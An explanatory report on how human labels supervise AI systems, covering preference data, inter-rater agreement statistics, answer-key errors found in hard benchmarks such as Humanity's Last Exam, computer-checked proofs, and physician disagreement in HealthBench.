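# Human supervision of AI on the hardest and highest-stakes tasks

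## What is supervision of an AI system, and how is its quality measured?

Supervision is any feedback to an AI system or its developers, given or checked by people, on how good an output is. Its basic unit is the label, a single recorded judgement of one item, such as "correct", "unsafe" or "A is better than B". The people who give labels are called annotators, and they range from temporary contractors to practising doctors and lawyers. Developers use labels to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and additional labels to test whether the training worked. These systems now do work that few people can do, and work where a mistake could injure someone. It is an open question whether people can judge that work reliably.

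### How labels enter training and testing

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but does not make it answer questions usefully. OpenAI's solution is still the simplest example of how people help fix this. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write ideal answers, known as demonstrations, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparative judgements, which are choices of the better of two outputs.

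From those pairs the team trained a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r. The scores have to predict the contractors' choices by this rule:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring behaviour more frequent. No person labelled anything at this stage, so the model could be rewarded for repeating a mistake that the contractors had made consistently.

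Cost explains much of the preference for comparisons. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), ideal answers are prohibitively expensive to collect at scale, and people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing one. Developers can also ask for ratings, say from 1 to 5, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, with revisions up to November 2026) describes training on rankings as the common practice. Lambert also notes that the winning answer only has to be better than the alternative shown and that both can be wrong, which matters a good deal for hard tasks.

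Machines have since taken over a large part of this work. Lambert reports that models now write better demonstrations than most people can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. When a program can check the result, such as the final answer to a maths problem or code that must pass tests, developers reward the model for passing the check. For other tasks, they increasingly use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that another model uses to score an answer, one criterion at a time. But Lambert notes that people still need to write benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and their correct answers, and that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

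Labels are also used to train safety classifiers, separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs by sorting text into safe and unsafe. Llama Guard, for example, was trained on human labels (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*). Developers also use labels in test sets, which are collections of items kept out of training. Some test sets have an answer key that a program uses to mark the model's answers. Others rely on people to judge each output, as Ouyang and colleagues did with prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. A single wrong label usually does little damage in a large training set, but in a test set it causes a right answer to be marked wrong, or a wrong one right, for every model tested.

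### Difficulty, checkability and consequence

"Hard to supervise" can mean several unrelated things. Difficulty is how likely a qualified person is to get the task wrong. Checkability is how easily and reliably someone can show that a finished output is right or wrong. Consequence, or "stakes", is how much harm a wrong output would do.

Difficulty, checkability and consequence can each be high while the other two are low. Dating an unsigned folk song to the right decade is difficult enough that a good musicologist could easily get it wrong, but nobody can confirm the answer and little depends on it. Writing a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, an example Lambert uses, is checkable, easy and harmless. Noting down a patient's penicillin allergy after an unrecorded phone call is easy for a nurse, but leaving it out could kill the patient, and someone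 reading the finished note couldn't tell that it was missing.

People most often confuse how hard a task is to do with how hard its result is to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which is slow to solve and trivial to check. A new diet is the opposite, because anyone can propose one in a sentence but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population. The essay also proposes a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. A task is most checkable when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and when a check takes seconds, runs on many solutions at once, closely reflects their quality and can rank one above another.

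People can also make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition maths problem, and with enough test cases, nobody needs to read the code to check it. But whoever writes the key still faces the difficulty of the task. If most specialists get a question wrong, the key's reliability depends on the specialist who wrote it.

Some tasks cannot have an answer key. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) call a task "crisp" if experts reliably agree on what counts as success, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. People readily recognise a picture of a bus, for example, though it is hard to specify what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human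 judgement is also systematically flawed. Their examples come from research, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about how an AI system will behave in other settings.

### Few labels, unreliable labels and missing cases

A shortage of supervision can take three forms, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest problem is a shortage of labels. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, compared with less than a cent for a judgement by an AI model. A small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and developers must book annotators for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. Developers can solve this problem by spending more and waiting longer, at least until they run out of qualified people to hire.

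Labels can also be unreliable even when there are many of them. HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating medical AI, contains 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. The typical case had only two graders, so for many of the split cases the recorded verdict would depend on which physician was asked.

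Finally, some cases have no labels, and labelling more ordinary outputs would not fill this gap. Some cases are too rare. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to flag several kinds of harmful content and found some of them too infrequent to show any significant difference between models. If one output in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of containing none. Other cases are too vaguely defined. The same team dropped a "potentially harmful" label because contractors had to speculate too much about how customers would use the text. Others are too dangerous to create. As Bowkis and colleagues stress, developers cannot safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm in order to watch what it does, so they test it in substitute situations and have to judge how far the results apply to real ones.

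### Measuring agreement

For many items, there is no independently known correct answer to check labels against. Researchers then usually measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often annotators who work separately give the same label. Even this figure is often missing: Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major papers on learning from human feedback in which most methods sections gave no agreement figures.

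The percentage of matching labels is the obvious measure of agreement between annotators, but it can make agreement look better than it is. If two annotators each read the same 100 outputs and mark 10 as unsafe, with 4 in common, their labels match on 88% of the outputs, even though they agree on only 4 of the 16 that either of them marked unsafe.

| | B: unsafe | B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: unsafe** | 4 | 6 |
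| **A: safe** | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 88 outputs out of 100. But two people who each flagged 10 outputs at random would agree on 82 on average, because both would call most things safe (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. The 0.33 is a fairer measure of agreement than the 88%, since each annotator did not flag six of the ten outputs that the other thought unsafe.

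Kappa has its own weakness because it depends on how common each label is. Suppose two annotators are each right 90% of the time, on safe and unsafe outputs alike, and err independently. If half the outputs are unsafe, their kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are unsafe, it drops to 0.25, even though the annotators are just as accurate. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time but had a kappa of 0.027, because nearly all the answers were the same. Published scales that call one range of kappa "fair" and another "substantial" are based on little more than their inventors' opinion, so it is better to look at the raw table of ratings as well.

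Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, the annotators disagree on 12% of outputs. Of their 200 labels, 20 are "unsafe", so two labels drawn at random from the pool would differ 18.1% of the time. These two rates give an alpha of 0.34. The two statistics are nearly equal in a case this simple. Alpha is useful because it works with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with scales on which a disagreement between 1 and 5 should count more than one between 4 and 5. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard data with a lower alpha.

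For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + leftover variance)

Researchers often treat an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) below 0.40 as poor and one of 0.75 or more as excellent. When three psychiatrists rated chatbot answers for Jafari and colleagues, the overall ICC was 0.269, meaning that only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the answers.

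The consistency version of the ICC ignores a constant gap between raters, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as disagreement. If one rater scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another scores the same answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) showed in *Intraclass correlation* that an absolute-agreement ICC lower than the consistency ICC is a sign of systematic error between raters.

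The variance in annotators' verdicts can be divided the same way. In HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas attributed only 2.4% of it to some physicians being stricter than others, 15.8% to the criterion, and the remaining 82% to the particular case or to chance. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

### Why agreement is not correctness

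All three statistics measure agreement among annotators, not whether the annotators are correct. The contractors who trained OpenAI's model in 2022 agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. On a two-way choice with a right answer, two independent annotators would agree that often if each were right about 84% of the time, or if each were right only about 16% of the time.

Annotators can agree perfectly and still be wrong. If ten of 100 outputs politely give dangerous medical advice and ten others are rude but harmless, two annotators who both flag only the rude ones have a kappa of 1 but miss every dangerous output. Experts can also agree on something false. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. A panel of those physicists would presumably have shown high agreement that it existed.

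What matters here is the kind of error. Random error differs from one annotator to the next, while systematic error pushes annotators in the same direction, or pushes one annotator the same way again and again. If annotators' scores share a bias b, and each also carries independent random error with variance σ², then the average of n scores has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

Adding annotators shrinks the last term towards zero but doesn't change b². If the bias is half a point and the random error is one point, a single annotator has an expected squared error of 1.25. A hundred annotators reduce it to 0.26, and adding more can't reduce it below 0.25.

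Majority votes behave similarly. If each of three independent annotators is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| Each annotator is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 90% |
| 60% of the time | 65% |
| 45% of the time | 43% |

When each annotator is right less than 50% of the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single annotator, and adding annotators lowers its accuracy further. With 101 annotators who are each right 45% of the time, the majority would be right only about 16% of the time. Annotators who do worse than chance on a yes-or-no question are being misled by something, such as a false answer that sounds authoritative. The formula also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned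 from the same textbook, their majority is also right 80% of the time, so the second and third annotators add no accuracy.

Researchers disagree about how much human error is systematic. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while preference data from AI models is the reverse. If so, averaging human labels should work well. But he also lists shared human biases that affect the data, including a preference for long answers and flattery, and Bowkis and colleagues expect systematic flaws on tasks that lack clear criteria. Both views could be right for different tasks. The rule of thumb seems most reliable for everyday chat, where annotators can recognize a good answer, and less reliable on problems they could not solve themselves.

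### What would count as evidence

To show that supervision gets worse with difficulty, a study needs a measure of difficulty that is independent of the labels being assessed, such as the error rate of other qualified people on the same tasks. It should keep the annotators, instructions, time allowed and stakes the same, and check the labels against something more reliable than another opinion, such as a proof, a laboratory result or a patient's later outcome. An error rate that rises with difficulty would be good evidence. Falling agreement would be weaker evidence, and only if each label's frequency stayed about the same as difficulty rose, because kappa also depends on how common each label is. Steady agreement would not settle the question, because annotators may make the same mistakes.

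The requirement for an outside measure is easy to break. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagree on borderline ones, but they measured an answer's quality by the same physicians' votes. They acknowledge this, and when they excluded the vote in question from the quality measure, the share of disagreement that quality could account for fell from 8.3% to 3.0%.

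Testing whether the stakes affect the reliability of supervision requires items that are equally difficult and equally easy to check but differ in how much harm a mistake would do, such as the same dose calculation for a vitamin and for insulin. More labeling errors on the insulin items would show that reliability falls as the stakes rise. Finding equally accurate but far fewer labels for high-stakes items, or none for whole classes of dangerous cases, would be a separate result. High disagreement about emergencies would not be enough to show an effect of stakes, since emergencies may simply be harder cases. Reliability could also rise with the stakes, because people may take more care, and institutions may pay for more reviewers, when a life depends on the answer.

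## Are the answer keys for the hardest questions less accurate?

Very hard question sets are a good place to look for a link between difficulty and unreliable supervision. Developers use them to compare the best models, every question has a recorded answer, and outside experts have checked many of those answers and found a lot of errors. It is less clear that difficulty caused the errors, because the way people built and audited these sets would have turned up many of them regardless of difficulty.

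### How Humanity's Last Exam was built

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The exam has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. Its creators wanted it to reach the limit of what specialists know. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. A prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors had to supply a short answer and a rationale, a written solution showing why the answer is right.

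Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with a free-form answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if only one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews and helped its author improve it. In a final round, organisers and expert reviewers chose which questions to keep.

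The reviewers mainly checked that a question was precise and followed the guidelines. They did not have to verify the full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. For many questions, the contributor may have been the only person who had worked out the answer before release.

Keeping only the questions that models failed also favoured wrong keys. A question with a wrong key almost always passes, because a model that answers it correctly does not match the key. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of them passed. They would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 16%. Nobody knows the real error rate before filtering, and some attempts were presumably new versions of the same question. But a filter that removes four-fifths of questions can multiply the error rate by up to five, even if contributors are no worse at answering hard questions than easy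 ones.

### Checking the keys of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published a check of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Using its own tools and a team of experts, it found that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the answers conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson and expect it to be a solid, and published figures for the noble gases on Earth leave it out. FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to stump models, which it thought had led contributors to write trick questions.

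An answer key can conflict with the literature and still be right, because HLE deliberately includes knowledge from contributors' own experiments, some of it unpublished. The Center for AI Safety and colleagues ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence confirming the key that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. So a good part of the gap between 18% and 29% probably comes from how each team settled disagreements.

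For HLE as a whole, the organisers asked students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full. They used the results to remove or revise similar questions, then repeated the exercise with 200 new ones. They finally estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the keys, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way for a sample of that size.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They recruited outside experts through two suppliers. Most of these experts had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine or computer science.

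In the first stage, these experts judged the question, the answer and the rationale separately. AI models also attempted each question eight times, which helped the team see where the models persistently disagreed with the key. Internal experts then passed a question only if they had positive evidence that both the question and the answer were sound. They passed 668 questions unchanged.

The second stage dealt with questions that looked repairable. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and internal experts chose or combined these proposals without changing what each question was supposed to test. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed "uncertain" because the experts disagreed, the questions relied on unstated assumptions, or nobody involved had the right knowledge.

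Probably more than 27% of HLE's keys were right, because some of the 1,143 revised questions needed only a better rationale, which does not affect scores, and some uncertain keys may be correct. The models' scores give a more useful estimate of how many items were faulty. On text-only items where the team changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%. On all text-only items it rose by 9.95 points. If its accuracy on the unchanged items stayed the same, the changed items make up 9.95/38.0 of the total, or about 26%. The results for four other models imply the same share. By this team's judgement, about a quarter of the text-only items therefore had a faulty question or key. Because reviewers could see what models had answered, some corrections may have moved keys towards the models' shared mistakes.

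Some of the errors had little to do with difficulty. One question described a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, but the nerve starts in the midbrain, a basic fact found in neuroanatomy textbooks.

### The physics audit

In September 2026, Ansari, Sun and colleagues, a team led from Yale, published *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, the most detailed audit of hard question sets so far. It covers six benchmarks. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics draw mainly on public exercises and exams, from undergraduate to Physics Olympiad level. Specialists wrote new questions for HLE-Physics (the physics part of HLE), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (research-level problems across physics).

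Faculty members and graduate researchers put each problem case into one of three categories:

- **Model error:** the question and key are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
- **Grader error:** the model's answer is right, but the automatic grader rejected it. PHYBench's grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the key was √6P/18, which is the same number.
- **Benchmark error:** the question or the key is defective. One HLE key was −√2, although the algebra in its own rationale leads to 2 − √2.

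| Benchmark | Questions | Reviewed | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CritPt | 70 | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |

On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, experts reviewed questions whether or not a model had failed them. On the other four benchmarks, they reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. For the three public-source sets, they blamed the benchmark or the grader for 148 of 152 failures.

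After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts on HLE-Physics was 78.7%, up from 47.3%. On CMT-Benchmark it was 87.2%, up from 61.0%. On CritPt, it rose from 32.3%, an average of five attempts, to 87.5%.

The CMT-Benchmark result is the most convincing because experts repaired 29 questions, dropped only one, and used the same grader before and after. On HLE-Physics the team dropped 86 questions, all of which the model had failed in the audit run, and dropping failures raises a score whether or not the questions were faulty. The original score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95 correct answers, so dropping the 86 questions would by itself raise the score to 82% (95 out of 116). The HLE-Physics result is therefore only as reliable as the reviewers' judgement that those questions were defective.

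The CritPt reviewers could not see the official answers, so they worked out their own for the 56 questions they had the expertise to review. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against those answers before anyone had repaired a question. Most of the increase must therefore come from the new answers, the different grading or the omission of 14 questions, and only a little from fixing poor wording.

Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failures on the four benchmarks where the team looked only at failures. They chose different categories for 56 of them, and a third person then decided. Most of these disputes were about whether to blame the question or the grader, but in 22 cases (11% of the 196) the reviewers disagreed about whether the model was at fault. They had also read an AI-generated preliminary review, which may have influenced them. Even if the verdict changed in all 22 cases, most of the failures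 would still be blamed on benchmarks and graders.

### Why good models' failures are mostly bad questions

"Most of the failures were the benchmark's fault" sounds like a statement about the benchmark, but it depends just as much on the model. Suppose a set has 1,000 questions and 5% of the keys are wrong. A model that solves half of the 950 sound questions fails the other 475. It also gets marked wrong on the 50 questions with wrong keys, which therefore cause 50 of its 525 failures, or about 10%. A better model that solves 95% of the sound questions fails only about 48 of them, and the same 50 wrong keys now cause about 51% of its failures. In general, if e is the share of wrong keys and s is the share of sound questions that the model solves:

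share of failures caused by wrong keys = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

| Sound questions solved | Failures caused by wrong keys, if 5% of keys are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

The answer keys are equally accurate in every row. As models improve, developers who study a model's failures to find its weaknesses will spend more of their time on faulty questions, and they will need experts to tell them which failures are real.

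Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, measured this effect on medical exam questions. They gave 3,076 questions to twelve models and had an AI auditor check the keys for three groups of them. After a second review, its objections stood for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed, 60 of the 445 on which leading models disagreed, and none of the 60 that every model solved. Auditing only the questions that every model missed would therefore give a defect rate of 61%. The 125 faulty questions make up 4% of the whole set, though the auditor did not check questions outside the three groups. Of the 125, 22 had a plainly wrong key, and most of the others were ambiguous or had a second defensible answer. An AI auditor may also share the other models' mistakes, so clinicians still need to confirm its verdicts.

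The same result shows why model failure is a poor measure of difficulty here. If an easy question has a wrong key, correct answers are marked wrong and the question looks hard. The questions that models fail will therefore have less accurate keys, almost by definition.

### Error rates in easier question sets

One way to reduce the problem is to count defects as a share of all the questions in a set and to prefer audits of randomly chosen questions. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are We Done with MMLU?* for MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects that range from general knowledge to professional law. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions in each subject. After adjusting for subject size, the team estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contained an error. In the five subjects where three annotators checked each other's work, their agreement on whether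 a question had an error, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.64 to 1.0.

| Question set | Level | Faulty share of all questions | Which questions the auditors checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general to professional | 6.5% | random sample |
| Medical exams | medical students and doctors | at least 4% | groups chosen by model results |
| UGPhysics | undergraduate | at least 18% | model failures |
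| PHYBench | up to Olympiad | at least 13% | model failures |
| PRISM-Physics | advanced | at least 26% | model failures |
| HLE | specialist | 15.4% | random sample |
| HLE-Physics | specialist | at least 43% | model failures |
| CritPt | research | 38% | 56 of 70 questions |
| CMT-Benchmark | research | 60% | all questions |

Harder benchmarks do still tend to have more errors. The random samples suggest that HLE's error rate is somewhat more than twice MMLU's, and the Yale-led team found more defects in the specialist-written physics sets than in the public ones. The team checked only the questions that the model got wrong, but that cannot explain the 43% defect rate for HLE-Physics, because checking the other questions could not have lowered it.

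The size of the trend is much less certain. Auditors found 15.4% of HLE's keys doubtful overall but at least 43% of the keys to its physics questions. Physics questions may be worse than the rest, but the figures also come from teams with different standards. Ansari and colleagues counted a missing assumption as a defect if nobody could infer it with certainty. For example, one CritPt question did not specify which of two common conventions to use for a particle's spin, and the choice changes the energy by a factor of four. A more lenient auditor might have accepted the question because a specialist could guess the convention.

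The sets also differ in how their questions were written and checked. Many of MMLU's questions come from existing exams and textbooks, where teachers and students had a chance to notice mistakes. Contributors wrote HLE's questions from scratch, tested them against models and submitted them for a review that did not require anyone to check the whole solution. Easy questions produced the same way might also have had a high error rate.

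Among the easier sets, errors do not follow difficulty closely. UGPhysics had more confirmed defects than PHYBench, although its problems are easier. In MMLU the worst subject was virology, where 57% of the questions had an error, many of them simple ones. Gema and colleagues suspect that whoever compiled the set made mistakes when copying questions from a textbook website or similar source. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used a set of statistics exams and checked the questions that almost every model missed. It reports two wrong keys among the 25 high-school multiple-choice questions and none among the 40 introductory-college and eight doctoral ones. These numbers are tiny, but they go against the trend of harder questions having more errors.

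Software can also produce wrong keys. In a benchmark on tax rules, the program that calculated the answers omitted the instruction that one line of the form could not go below zero. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports that restoring it changed 27 of 300 keys, or 9%. Other keys contain mistakes that a good school pupil could find. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes keys that treated percentage growth as adding the same amount each time.

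Better, though anecdotal, evidence suggests that difficulty itself causes some errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark whose expert contributors had to write out full solutions to their own questions. In several cases, this revealed that their original answer was wrong. Discussions with other contributors uncovered more mistakes, some of them major. The organisers also asked contributors to recheck every question of theirs that no model could solve, which is a sensible response to the selection effect.

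The answer keys for the hardest questions are probably less accurate, but much of the difference seems to come from how people collected and checked them. None of these audits compared easy and hard questions that the same people wrote and reviewed in the same way, so nobody knows how much of the gap would remain under better procedures.

Wrong keys can also hide real failures. If a model scores 95% on a simple test, its remaining errors can be mistaken for bad labels. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity, and found that the leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems. Noise in the original labels had hidden these failures. Models can also get credit for wrong answers. On MMLU's professional law and formal logic questions,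 Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, perhaps because they had memorised the published answers.

### Hard proofs that a computer can check

Some difficult work is easy to check, and mathematical proof is the clearest example. A proof can take decades to find, but a computer can check it once someone writes it in the language of a proof checker such as Lean, stating every definition and justifying every step. A small core program then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. This requires no understanding of why the proof works, and it is just as accurate for harder theorems.

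In 2026 checking proofs by computer became a practical way to supervise AI. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The proof checker Lean rejects a proof if a wrong sign makes one of its steps invalid, even if human readers missed the error.

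An even harder case followed in November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This problem in the theory of computation, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The Lean versions made a reliable check possible even though nobody had an answer key and very few people could have judged a proof quickly.

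People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem if a definition is slightly off. This check takes expertise, but the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

Automatic checking alone is not enough. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics both used programs to compare a model's formula with the key, and those programs wrongly rejected 88 of the 130 answers that the physicists reviewed. Lean avoids this problem because it checks the argument itself instead of comparing final answers. Similarly, running the code can correct some labels in software security. But no program could have determined which spin convention the CritPt question's author intended.

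## Do clinicians agree less about AI answers when a life is at stake?

No program can check a chatbot's reply to someone who has mentioned suicide the way Lean can check a proof, so developers depend on clinicians to judge such replies when they train and test chatbots. When Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to judge chatbot answers, the psychiatrists disagreed most about those involving psychosis, suicide and self-harm. In another 2026 study, also about suicide risk, clinicians mostly agreed. Danger to life probably explains little of this difference. It seems to depend more on how researchers word the questions and train the clinicians, and on how much the clinicians know about the patient.

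### Disagreement in ordinary medicine

Clinicians also disagree about patients when no AI is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2015 study of pathologists reading breast biopsies, in which only 75.3% of diagnoses were concordant. For atypia, where cells look abnormal but are not cancer, the figure was 48%.

Pathologists also sometimes disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who saw the same tissue again months later repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of cancers still confined to the milk ducts, and 53% of cases of atypia, which is on the boundary between healthy tissue and cancer. Invasive cancer is the most dangerous of these diagnoses, and pathologists make it the most consistently, presumably because it is the easiest to recognise.

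Psychiatric diagnosis is even less reliable. In tests of the fifth edition of psychiatry's standard diagnostic manual, clinicians assessed the same patients separately. Kappa was between 0.60 and 0.79 for some conditions, 0.28 for major depression, and below 0.20 for others. Those clinicians could question the patient, whereas someone judging a chatbot's answer often sees only a few lines of text.

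### HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's test for medical chatbots, uses rubrics that 262 physicians wrote for conversations about health. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an AI grader decides which criteria an answer meets. To check the grader, 186 of the physicians marked answers as "met" or "not met" on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed these 60,896 judgements.

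The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two labels picked at random would differ about 35% of the time. Physicians actually disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which implies an alpha of roughly 0.37, well below the usual minimum of 0.667. The AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a low standard.

Disagreement was 25.8% on the emergency referrals theme, which tests whether the chatbot sends people to urgent care when they need it. It was higher (30.0%) on context seeking, which tests whether the chatbot asks for missing information, and lowest (19.2%) on hedging, which tests whether it expresses the right amount of uncertainty.

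The disagreement rate for emergency referrals was only 3.3 percentage points above the average. Even that gap may be unrelated to danger, because the rates are not adjusted for how often physicians marked "met", which may vary by theme. Medical specialty also made little difference. Borgohain and Mariathas used an AI model to assign each conversation to a specialty, and physicians disagreed on 24.1% of emergency medicine cases, 20.8% of family medicine cases and 25.0% of eye cases. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties was statistically significant.

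### Why physicians split on an answer

In Borgohain and Mariathas's statistical model, 81.8% of the variance was a "case-level residual", which neither the physician nor the criterion explains. Because the model had no term for the answer itself, this residual includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between good and bad answers, on which both physicians may have agreed.

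The published figures allow a rough split of the variance. If two physicians differ on 22% of cases, disagreement about the same answer contributes a variance of 0.11 (half of 0.22) out of a total of 0.18. Differences in how strict physicians are overall account for only 0.004 of that. So about 70% of the residual variance comes from disagreement over the same answer, and about 30% from differences between answers.

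Some of that disagreement arises because physicians view a case differently, and some because the same physician would have labeled it differently on another day. Nobody knows the proportions, because no physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice. The biopsy figures suggest that physicians' inconsistency with their own labels could explain much of the disagreement, at least for borderline cases.

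Physicians split on 38.5% of cases in the group of answers that met the fewest criteria, where fewer than half of the votes were "met", and on only 1.9% of cases where nearly all of the votes were "met". Part of this pattern may be automatic, since nearly unanimous votes leave little room for disagreement. Even so, physicians' disagreement about borderline answers is a reason to expect low agreement in safety testing, where developers often choose difficult conversations on purpose.

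Missing information had a clearer effect. A separate group of physicians had sorted some of the HealthBench prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Clinicians split 28.0% of the time when context was missing or the wording was unclear and 13.2% of the time otherwise, so the odds of a split were 2.55 times as high. The odds were not detectably different when medicine had no settled answer, although the margin of error allows for odds up to 25% higher.

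If the evidence on a treatment is mixed, two well-informed physicians can agree that a good answer should make that clear. But if someone writes only that their chest feels tight, one physician may picture a 25-year-old who has just been running and another a 60-year-old smoker, and they will judge an answer that recommends rest differently.

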